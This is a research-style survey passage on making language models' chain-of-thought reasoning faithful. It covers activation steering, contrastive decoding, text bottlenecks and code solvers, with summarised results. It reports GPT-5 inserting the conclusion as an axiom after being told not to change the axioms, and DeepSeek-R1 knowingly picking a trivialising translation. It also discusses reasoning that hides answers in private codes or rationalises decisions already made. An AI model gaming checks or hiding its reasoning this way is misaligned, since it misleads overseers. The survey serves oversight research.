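Developers can change how a trained model reasons or answers without altering its weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it writes. Contrastive decoding adjusts the probabilities of the answer's tokens so that the answer depends more on the reasoning. Most attempts to steer a model towards faithfulness have instead aimed to make its reasoning mention hints.

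### Building and applying a steering vector

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each token position, which is called the residual stream. To build a steering vector for acknowledgement, researchers give a model questions with hints and sort the traces by whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They average the activations at one layer over each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

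```
v  = (mean activation over traces that mention the hint)
     − (mean activation over traces that do not)
v̂  = v / ‖v‖
h′ = h + α v̂
```

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, h′ is its steered value and α is the strength. The software repeats the addition at every token the model generates, including the answer.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the group averages are (4, 1) and (1, 5), then v is (3, −4), which has length 5, and v̂ is (0.6, −0.8). With α = 5, steering moves an activation of (2, 3) to (5, −1). With α = 2.5, it moves the activation half as far.

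Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared four ways of building the vector:

- Contrastive: average the model's own traces, after a judge model has sorted them.
- Synthetic: average completions written from templates, which saves running the model and grading its output.
- Specific optimisation: use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model more likely to write completions acknowledging a particular hint.
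- Generic optimisation: do the same with a completion that only promises to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any.

To choose a layer to steer, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict whether a trace mentioned the hint, then picked the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on test traces. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random trace that mentions the hint above a random trace that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes always separated the training traces perfectly, because the activations had more dimensions than there were traces to fit. On test traces from GPQA, they scored only 0.61 to 0.70, so the choice of layer there may have been close to arbitrary. For Gemma-3 12B, that choice ranged from layer 7 to layer 41 depending on the hint.

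### Steering towards acknowledgement

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) found directions linked to faithfulness in the middle and late layers of reasoning models. Steering along them achieved a recovery rate of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from text the model had not written worked about as well as those built from its own traces.

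The recovery rate counts only traces that were unfaithful before steering. Nguyen and colleagues instead report the net change over all traces. Suppose a model answers 150 questions that contain hints, once without steering and once with it. Steering adds an acknowledgement of the hint to 45 traces and removes one from 6, so the net change is (45 − 6)/150 = +0.26. If 60 of the 150 traces lacked an acknowledgement without steering, the recovery rate is 45/60, or 75%.

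The recovery rate can be high even when steering has a weak effect. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, 22% of all traces gained an acknowledgement and 16% lost one. About 45% had lacked one at the start, so the recovery rate was roughly 49%, slightly above the best figure from Occhipinti and colleagues. But the net change was only 6 percentage points, and much of that was probably random disturbance. Occhipinti and colleagues report low collateral effects, which suggests that their result was cleaner.

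Nguyen and colleagues steered three models, Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They used four hints, all pointing to a wrong option: a Stanford professor's opinion (like the guess in the multiplication example), metadata that listed an answer, a snippet of grading code, and a tip obtained through unauthorised access. They tested all four hints on GPQA but only the professor's opinion on MMLU and BBH, with 129 to 165 test questions for each combination.

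Steering reliably increased acknowledgement only in Gemma-3 12B. The effect on Gemma-3 4B was close to zero throughout, and Qwen-3.5 9B showed at most a small gain on GPQA. The table gives the results for Gemma-3 12B with the professor's hint, a contrastive vector and α = 5. Hidden use is the share of traces choosing the hinted option whose reasoning does not mention the hint.

| Question set | Layer | Gained acknowledgement | Lost acknowledgement | Net change | Hidden use | Change in accuracy |
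|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | 29% | 3% | +0.26 | 0.31 → 0.05 | −0.07 |
| BBH | 3 | 13% | 3% | +0.10 | 0.33 → 0.23 | +0.01 |
| GPQA | 15 | 22% | 16% | +0.06 | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.00 |

On MMLU, acknowledgement rose from 0.62 to 0.89. The model chose the hinted option 35% of the time, compared with 32% before, so steering did not simply draw it towards the hint. Hidden use fell from about 16 traces to 3 on the 160 test questions, a large proportional drop but one based on few traces. The steered layer also differed between question sets, so the advantage on MMLU may come partly from steering at layer 10.

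The vector's origin made little difference. All four methods of building it raised acknowledgement on MMLU by 0.24 to 0.28. Vectors built from one hint or question set also worked about as well in other settings as vectors built for those settings. Across question sets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with how well steering worked in the new setting, but at only 0.22 with how well it worked in the original one. Shared noise inflates the first figure, but the pattern held after controlling for it.

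For the professor's hint on GPQA, the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the averaged ones but had similar effects. So there seem to be several unrelated ways to push this model into mentioning a hint, rather than a single internal direction for faithfulness.

Steering also made some output worse. The largest fall in accuracy was the 7 points on MMLU, where steering also had its greatest benefit. The proportion of degenerate traces, which loop or become incoherent, rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on average and by 0.08 in the worst case, Qwen-3.5 9B with the grading code on GPQA. Results at strengths of 2.5 and 7.5 were similar to those at 5, so weaker steering might keep the benefit and do less harm, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test low enough strengths to find out.

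### Acknowledgement without dependence

These results are evidence about whether the model discloses a hint, not whether its answer depends on its reasoning, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether editing or truncating the reasoning changed the answer more often with steering than without it. Their judge also counted any mention of the hint as acknowledgement, whether or not the model followed it. The published rates for MMLU imply that acknowledgement rose from about 69% to 95% among traces that chose the hinted option, and from about 59% to 86% among those that did not. A model can honestly mention a hint and then reject it. But because the rise was almost the same in both groups, steering seems to have made the model mention the professor more in general, rather than specifically report what influenced it.

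An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that models leave hints out because statements in a chain of thought usually serve a function, and mentioning the hint may not help the model reach its answer. If so, steering the model to mention the hint adds a sentence it didn't need. A larger token budget may be a simpler way to get the same result, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that it greatly increased how often models mentioned hints. In some of the models tested, more than half of the traces that a hint test flagged as unfaithful passed other faithfulness tests. The paper recommends using causal mediation and corruption tests alongside hint tests.

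Another way to build the vector is to sort the examples by what happens inside the model. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) asked models two-step questions, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model answered "Sweden" first and explained afterwards. They counted the explanation as faithful if they could also read the intermediate fact it gave, here Ingmar Bergman, from the model's hidden states while it processed the question. They then subtracted the average activation for unfaithful explanations from the average for faithful ones.

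Steering with this vector made 8.7% to 11.1% of unfaithful explanations faithful in three Gemma 2 models. Subtracting an existing vector for hallucination did nearly as well, at 8.5% to 10.0%, so the new vector may mostly discourage false statements. A fact's presence in the hidden states also doesn't prove that the model used it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, so although NeuroFaith can bring an explanation closer to the model's internal state, it has no bearing on whether reasoning written before an answer is necessary for that answer.

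### Steering answers the model has already settled on

Researchers have also used steering to find out how much a model has decided before it starts to reason. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models with up to nine billion parameters four tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as spotting anachronisms. They recorded activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:" and subtracted the average before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social judgements, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

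Adding or subtracting this direction during the reasoning often flipped the answer, and did so more often than random perpendicular vectors of the same length, especially in the larger models. Without steering, one model reasoned correctly about a sentence in which the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When steered towards "yes, plausible", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and answered that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

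Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows the model reaching its answer without relying on its reasoning. But they steered every generated token, including the final answer, so the vector may simply have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer to separate the two explanations. Many of the flips were also incoherent. In a sample of 200, a judge model labelled 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, and found both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow in 108.

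Their tests on the reasoning text itself suggest that an early answer is not final. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronisms task, where reasoning did little for accuracy. These models could usually reach the same answer without their reasoning, but they often followed it when it pointed to a different one. A test of necessity that only deletes the reasoning would therefore miss much of its influence.

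The evidence is less clear for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues steered one of these models, GPT-OSS 20B, its answers flipped hardly more often than with random vectors. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks to study whether a model would call an external tool. A probe applied before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

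At the strongest settings, steering along the tool-call direction flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, which is good evidence that the direction itself mattered. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

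Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such traces as rationalisations of a decision the model has already made. But the steering may have changed the reasoning first, which then led to the tool call. Their results give some support to this second reading. With reasoning switched on, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one benchmark and 53% on the other. With reasoning off, it flipped 29% and 27%. Switching reasoning off should have made little difference if the model had already decided before reasoning. However, longer output also gives the vector more tokens to act on, which could explain the difference instead. Giving the steered reasoning to an unsteered model would show how much of the effect comes from the text.

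Whether an answer forms early also depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy MMLU questions, probes could identify the final answer far earlier than a monitor reading the text could. On difficult GPQA questions, the models' internal predictions developed as they reasoned. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that models record a belief about each option before reasoning, and that steering this belief makes them invent supporting arguments. It also reports that such post-hoc reasoning is less common in step-by-step mathematics.

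MMLU is also where steering for acknowledgement worked best. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that the large gain in disclosure may have been on questions where the written reasoning was least necessary.

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues compared types of model on analytical and commonsense problems. They found that distilled reasoning models relied heavily on their written reasoning, while instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used it to justify an answer they had already reached.

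Developers could, in principle, use these methods to suppress an early answer so that the model has to work the answer out in text. Cox and colleagues propose steering against post-hoc reasoning but have not tried it. In the nearest existing work, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues scored each reasoning step by its causal effect on the final prediction and found that only a small subset had much effect. In a post about the work, they report that a direction in the model's activations corresponds to whether it "thinks" through a step, and that they can steer along this direction. This targets the answer's dependence on the reasoning more directly than a vector for mentioning hints does. Any such attempt would need careful controls, since *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that steering can appear to repair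 reasoning when it only changes how often a model gives each label.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding leaves the reasoning as it is and changes how the model turns it into an answer. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, adapts a technique that other researchers developed to make models rely on supplied documents instead of their memory. At each answer token, the model runs twice, once with the question q and the reasoning r, and once with the question alone. The method then favours tokens that the reasoning has made more likely:

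```
p̂(token) ∝ p(token | q, r) × [ p(token | q, r) / p(token | q) ]^α

or, in terms of logits (the model's raw scores):

(1 + α) · logits(q, r) − α · logits(q)
```

At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. Raising α penalises tokens that the question alone makes likely. The new distribution maximises the expected log of the ratio in brackets, minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the ordinary distribution. A larger α therefore lets the answer differ more from the model's ordinary output.

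The table applies the formula with α = 1 to two invented cases, treating each answer as a single token. In the first, the reasoning correctly reaches 1,692, but the professor's guess biases the model towards 1,702. In the second, there is no guess and the model can multiply internally, but its reasoning contains the error "47 × 6 = 292" and reaches 1,702.

| Case | Answer | Question alone | Question and reasoning | After contrast |
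|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, misleading guess | 1,692 | 10% | 45% | 86% |
| | 1,702 | 90% | 55% | 14% |
| Wrong reasoning, no guess | 1,692 | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| | 1,702 | 20% | 40% | 64% |

For the first answer in the table, the calculation is 0.45²/0.10 = 2.03, and for the competing answer it is 0.55²/0.90 = 0.34. Dividing 2.03 by the total gives 86%. The method recovers the right answer in the first case and loses it in the second. The formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. It treats the model's own knowledge of the product the same as the professor's guess, because both affect the answer through the question.

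To test whether answers depended on the reasoning, Yamaguchi had Qwen3-8B answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K using its own reasoning, the correct reasoning supplied with the problem, or reasoning from a different problem. For comparison, Yamaguchi added the scores from the question alone instead of subtracting them.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Own reasoning | Correct reasoning | Reasoning from another problem |
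|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 89.2% | 94.9% | 43.4% |
| Contrastive decoding | 89.9% | 95.8% | 27.8% |
| Adding the scores | 81.3% | 83.4% | 50.8% |

When the model was given the reasoning for a different problem, contrastive decoding lowered its accuracy from 43.4% to 27.8%. This is the clearest evidence that the answer depends more on the reasoning. Unlike the steering experiments on acknowledgement, this test measures how changing the reasoning affects the answer. But a model that relied only on the written reasoning would almost never get these problems right. The model still sees the question in one of the method's two runs, so contrastive decoding reduces the question's direct influence on the answer but doesn't eliminate it.

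Accuracy also rose by about two percentage points on sets of commonsense, algebra and harder exam questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 17.2% to 27.6%. That baseline is oddly low for a model that solves 89% of GSM8K, and the prompt told the model to answer briefly, so some of the gain may come from changes in how it formatted its answers. The method needs no training and increased the time per question by only 1.5%, because the second run applies only to the short answer. The strength, α, matters more than it did for the steering vectors. Yamaguchi chose α = 1 from values between 0.1 and 5, and found that setting it too high reduced accuracy even though the answers relied more on the reasoning.

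To see where the gains came from, an annotator checked the model's reasoning on all 1,319 test problems. The reasoning was correct in 1,201 cases, and contrastive decoding fixed 10 of the 33 wrong answers in this group without spoiling any right ones. In the 118 cases with incorrect reasoning, it changed nothing. Ordinary decoding had reached the right answer in only eight of these, so there were few right answers to spoil. Even if the method spoiled nearly a third of such answers, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none spoiled in eight cases.

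The risk would be greater for a model that often corrects its own mistakes without saying so, because contrastive decoding works against those corrections. Yamaguchi suggests adjusting α to the quality of the reasoning, but this would require a reliable way to tell good reasoning from bad before the model answers.

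## Making the model answer from its visible reasoning alone

Contrastive decoding weakens the direct path, but the model can still read the question when it answers. In a text bottleneck, the model reads the question and writes its reasoning, then the software deletes the question and the model has to answer from the reasoning alone.

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer from their visible reasoning alone. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, and here the state is the reasoning. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) use the word for a different method, which reduces the compute needed for long reasoning by limiting how much earlier text the model reads.

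### What deleting the question guarantees

With the bottleneck, the model's answer depends only on the visible reasoning, p(A|C), instead of on both the prompt and the reasoning, p(A|P,C). In the multiplication example, the model would answer from "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282", without access to the original numbers or the professor's guess unless its reasoning repeated them.

The model receives only the text of its reasoning and computes new cached states from it, which discards whatever the old cached states held about the question. This makes the reasoning complete by construction, because the question can't affect the answer once the text is fixed. It also makes the text as a whole necessary, because nothing else the model receives differs from one question to another.

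If the question is deleted before the model answers, training also has to teach the model to write reasoning that contains enough information to reach the answer. Otherwise, the model could write "Multiply by the tens, multiply by the units, then add the two results", which leaves out the numbers, and would then have to guess the product.

### How the training works

Let A* be the correct answer, C the reasoning that the model in training writes, and C₀ the reasoning that a frozen copy of the original model writes for the same question. The reward is:

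```
R = ln p_θ(A*|C) − ln p₀(A*|C₀)
```

Here p_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. The reward is positive if the model being trained gives the correct answer a higher probability after its own reasoning than the frozen copy does after its own.

In most reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed score from outside the model. Here it depends on the model's own weights, because the same model writes the reasoning and predicts the answer from it. The gradient of the expected reward therefore has two terms:

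```
∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ ln p_θ(C|P)  +  ∇ ln p_θ(A*|C) ]
```

The first term, the policy gradient, makes the model more likely to write reasoning that earned a high reward. The second, the reward gradient, makes it more likely to give the correct answer after reading the reasoning it has already written. Viteri and colleagues weight the two equally.

The drawback of the second term is that a model learning to write and read reasoning at the same time could, in principle, settle on a private code. In a 2025 version of the paper, a frozen copy of the model predicted the answer, so the reasoning had to be readable by a model that was not learning new conventions.

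A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 discourages the model from writing text that the frozen copy would be unlikely to produce. Viteri and colleagues also cap the length of the reasoning at 50 tokens for ARC-Challenge and SVAMP (a set of simple arithmetic word problems), 100 for GSM8K, and 150 for MMLU and for sums of 15 numbers. In the 2025 version, they note that the argument for a cap depends on the reasoning being shorter than what the model has to predict, because otherwise the model could just write the prediction into it. The answer to an exam question, for example, is a single letter, which fits under any of the caps. Only one experiment meets the condition. In it, the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens of reasoning and then predicts the next 100 tokens of the article.

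One training step works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes several traces in parallel. The frozen copy writes its own.
2. The software deletes the question. The model reads each of its traces and gives a probability for the correct answer, and the frozen copy does the same with its trace.
3. The software takes logarithms and subtracts to get the reward for each trace.
4. It subtracts the average reward in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
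5. It computes the two gradient terms, using the advantage in place of the raw reward in the first, adds the KL penalty and adjusts a small set of added weights.

The table shows steps 2 to 4 for four invented traces, treating the answer 1,692 as one token. Given the frozen copy's trace, that answer has a probability of 5%.

| Trace | Probability of 1,692 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. The sum is 1,692." | 80% | 2.77 | 1.26 |
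| "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282." | 40% | 2.08 | 0.63 |
| "Multiply by the tens, then the units, and add." | 10% | 0.69 | −0.63 |
| "The professor guessed 1,702, which is probably right." | 5% | 0.00 | −1.26 |

The update makes the first two traces more likely and the last two less likely. Both of the first two contain the same multiplications, but the first scores higher than the second because it also states the result. The objective therefore rewards a model for writing its answer into its reasoning, whether or not the earlier steps helped produce that answer.

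### The cost in accuracy

To measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance, Viteri and colleagues trained a variant of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, that still had access to the question when it answered. They kept the length caps and other settings the same.

| Task | Before training | Answers from reasoning alone | Also sees the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | −6.2 |
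| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | −13.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | +1.3 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | −1.0 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | −3.6 |

The differences on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and the sums are well within the margin of error. MMLU accounts for nearly three-quarters of the difference in the mean.

The scores before training are too low to be a useful baseline. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Much of the rise during training may come from the model learning to work within the format, so the comparison with the matched variant is more informative than the one with the untrained model.

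That comparison has weaknesses too. The margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not random variation between training runs. In the 2025 version, which used a different training recipe, three runs on GSM8K ended at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%, a spread larger than the 6.2-point difference in the table. Simpler recipes also did better on GSM8K with the bottleneck still in place. Dropping the reward gradient gave 62.2%, and training only on the best traces gave 61.6%. With a well-chosen recipe, the bottleneck may therefore reduce accuracy by almost nothing on this kind of problem, although picking the best of several recipes by their test scores makes the bottleneck look better than it is.

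However, the matched variant may be a weak baseline. On the Wikipedia task, the bottlenecked model predicted the continuation better than the variant that could also see the preceding text, with an average log-probability of −2.56 against −2.90. Extra information should not make a well-trained model worse, so the variant had probably not learned to use it. Both models also had the same cap on reasoning length. A model free to write thousands of tokens might do much better on hard problems, and the comparison does not measure how much capability the cap removes.

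The method works better on some models than on others. The smaller Qwen3 4B reached 71.6% on GSM8K and 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but its accuracy on sums rose only from 0.0% to 0.5%.

### Why MMLU loses most

MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and Lanham and colleagues found that models can often answer its questions without writing any reasoning first. A model that still has the question can therefore answer from it directly even when its reasoning is poor, whereas a bottlenecked model has only its reasoning to work from. If that reasoning contains only general remarks about the subject, the model no longer has access to the answer options.

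This can't be the whole explanation, because models also answer ARC-Challenge questions well without reasoning, and the bottleneck didn't lower accuracy there. The results may differ because ARC-Challenge consists mostly of short school science questions, while MMLU covers dozens of subjects, and some of its questions include a passage or a legal case that is hard to condense into 150 tokens.

The training recipe also contributed to the gap. A variant that left out a normalisation step reached 62.8% on MMLU, closing more than half of the 13-point gap, while dropping the reward gradient lowered the score to 46.6%. So a good part of the gap seems to reflect how hard it is to train the model to write down what it knows. In principle, a bottlenecked model could match a model answering directly by writing only its answer as its reasoning, such as "The answer is C", but that reasoning would be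 useless to an overseer.

For tasks that depend on the exact wording of a long input, such as editing a document, the model would have to copy much of the input into its reasoning. A less drastic option is to keep the question but [mask it from the answer tokens](#blocking-the-answers-direct-access-to-the-question).

### Corrupting the reasoning

To test how much the bottlenecked model and the variant that could see the question relied on their reasoning, Viteri and colleagues damaged that reasoning and compared how much accuracy each model lost. They deleted random tokens, replaced random characters, replaced digits, and cut text from the start or the end, each at five levels from 20% to 100%. The table shows how many more percentage points the bottlenecked model lost than the other, averaged over the five levels.

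| Task | Random deletion | Cut from the start | Cut from the end | Average of all five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 42.4 | 43.9 | 6.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP | 20.4 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.9 | 4.4 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 12.4 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | −0.3 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

Viteri and colleagues take the larger losses as evidence that the bottlenecked model relies more on its reasoning. It does, but partly because of its design. When all the reasoning is removed, the bottlenecked model can only guess because it can't see the question, while the other model can still try to answer from the question. The gap partly measures how useful the question is as a backup, and is weak evidence of whether training improved the reasoning itself.

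The expected gap did not appear on the sums. Both models got about 98% right with intact reasoning, and each lost roughly half of its correct answers when a fifth of the characters in the reasoning were replaced. This is probably because adding 15 numbers takes too many dependent steps for the model to do without writing them down, so the model that could see the question relied on its running totals as much as the one that couldn't. The bottleneck adds little dependence on tasks that already force the model to reason in text, and mainly affects tasks that the model could have done directly.

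The reasoning may be least informative on those tasks. On ARC-Challenge, cutting text from the start hurt the bottlenecked model far more than the other model, while cutting text from the end made much less difference. What the model needed to answer seems to have been near the beginning of its 50 tokens, as one would expect if it named its option first and then filled the remaining space. On GSM8K, where a worked solution leads up to its result, cuts from the end did more to separate the two models.

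Random damage can't show whether the model follows the steps or copies a stated result. A better test would change one step and leave the conclusion alone, as in "47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 382. The sum is 1,692," where 382 should be 282. If the model still answered 1,692, it would be relying on the last sentence and not on the multiplications before it.

The Wikipedia results are weaker than they look, because it is easier to make a model depend on a 50-token summary when it is predicting badly anyway. The bottlenecked model's loss in log-probability exceeded the other model's by 0.24 nats at 20% damage and by 0.98 nats at 100%. But in the 2025 version, the bottlenecked model predicted only 10.5% of the tokens correctly after training, compared with 16.9% for ordinary Llama on the same stretch of an article. Viteri and colleagues suspected that an awkward prompt format caused the low accuracy.

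### Whether other models can read the reasoning

A bottlenecked model might pass on its answer in a private code, for example by starting its reasoning with a particular word whenever the answer is C. To check for this, Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to three other models, Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As training went on, the reasoning became more useful to all three, roughly in step with its usefulness to Llama. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not decode anything sophisticated, because it is far smaller than the other models.

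This is good evidence that the reasoning doesn't convey the answer mainly through a code on GSM8K, since a model that had never learned even a simple code couldn't use it. But reasoning that merely states the answer would transfer just as well, and the published examples do state it. One trace adds 15 numbers correctly, writes "The answer is 761" and then rambles until it reaches the length cap. In the 2025 version, the share of GSM8K traces that contained the correct answer word for word rose during training. On sums, that share reached 90% in some runs with a Mistral model.

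GPT-2 can't solve these word problems, so its improvement probably came from copying a number near the end of the text. The test would be more informative about the steps if the experimenters first removed every statement of the final answer. If stronger models could still work out the answer from what was left, the steps would have to contain useful information.

Transfer also can't rule out a code that carries something besides the answer, and the test covered only one question set. [Even a short text can hide the answer](#checking-enforced-reasoning-for-hidden-channels) to a multiple-choice question without looking unusual, because the answer is just one of four letters.

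Viteri and colleagues concede that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to justify it. They think the KL penalty and the length cap make this unlikely in practice, but neither seems well suited to preventing it. The KL penalty favours text that the original model would be likely to write, which includes plausible justifications. A tight length cap favours stating the answer over showing the work. The difficulty of the task is a stronger protection, because a model that cannot add 15 numbers without writing out the steps has no early answer to justify.

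The bottleneck also doesn't make the model disclose what influenced it. A hint can still shape the written steps without being mentioned, as the patient attributes did in the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues.

### Letting a solver execute the reasoning

A text bottleneck still uses a neural network to interpret the reasoning, while an older approach uses a conventional program. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate each question into a mixture of plain-language comments and code. A deterministic solver then ran the code and returned the answer. They used Python for mathematics, Python or the logic language Datalog for questions that combine several facts, a planning language for household robot tasks, and a small set of rules for family relationships.

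For the multiplication question, the model might write:

```
# 1. What is 47 times the tens of 36?
tens = 47 * 30
# 2. What is 47 times the units of 36?
units = 47 * 6
# 3. What is the product?
answer = tens + units
```

The answer is then whatever Python computes. Because the solver always gives the same output for the same code, H(A|C) is zero, so the code is sufficient and completeness follows. Anyone can change a line, rerun the program and see what happens to the answer.

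Lyu and colleagues tested this with Codex, a model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023. The table shows accuracy on six of their ten question sets.

| Task | Answer only | Ordinary reasoning | Code run by a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 31.5% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Date Understanding | 51.3% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 42.0% | 48.5% | 58.9% |
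| SayCan (robot plans) | 82.5% | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 63.9% | 72.5% | 63.0% |

Forcing the answer to depend on the reasoning came with higher accuracy on most tasks here. When Codex wrote the same kind of code but had to predict the output itself, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to about its level without any reasoning. The solver made up for the model's poor arithmetic. Current models calculate far better, so they would probably gain much less from a solver.

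On StrategyQA, Codex did no better with a solver than when it answered immediately. The dataset's questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, depend more on knowing facts than on deriving anything from them. Lyu and colleagues found that 29% of the errors they examined involved faulty syntax, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. They also suggest that writing Datalog made it harder for the model to recall relevant facts.

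### What the solver cannot check

The solver's guarantee covers only the step from code to answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to code remains opaque. A model that relied on the professor could write `answer = 1702`, and Python would return 1,702. The comments offer no protection against this, because nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code.

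The model can also supply facts that the solver cannot check. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the density of each, and the solver only compares the two numbers. In the StrategyQA cases where the answer was correct, human raters judged the reasoning fully correct only about two-thirds of the time. In one case, Codex correctly answered that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but its reasoning stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

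*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar pipeline for logic problems and describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) examines whether current models meet that condition. The study gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to turn the premises into axioms in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then prove or refute a conclusion. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its axioms but not that the axioms match the English.

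When each model wrote the axioms and the proof in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported that they could not find a proof rather than forcing one, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. But when the researchers split the work into two stages and told the model not to change the axioms in the second, GPT-5 added an axiom of its own in 107 of 909 attempts over three runs of all the problems. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove.

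Adding the conclusion as an axiom is the formal equivalent of writing "The answer is C" in a text bottleneck. The proof is valid and the answer depends on it, but the proof contains no reasoning. Software can easily catch this by comparing the axioms before and after. The second stage was also not a true bottleneck, because GPT-5 could still read the original problem. In one case, it added the conclusion as an axiom and completed the proof, but then reported "Uncertain" instead of the conclusion it had proved, apparently because it recognised that the axiom was illegitimate.

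DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they occurred in the first translation. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place, and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. The model noted in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading. In another problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a statement that Max adores the design. The language model judge missed this error, although a person comparing the phrase with its translation would probably notice it.

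Splitting the work also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 85% to 70% on one set of problems and from 72% to 59% on the other, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by 10 and 5 percentage points. These scores count only the attempts that Lean could process, and the two-stage setup produced fewer of them, so the drop across all attempts was larger.

### Which tasks a solver can handle

A solver only works on questions that the model can express exactly in a formal language, such as arithmetic, scheduling and puzzles with explicit rules. This excludes most questions that require judgement, such as whether an essay is persuasive or a plan is ethical. Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned about a model planning to sabotage its developer's work, which could rarely be expressed formally either.

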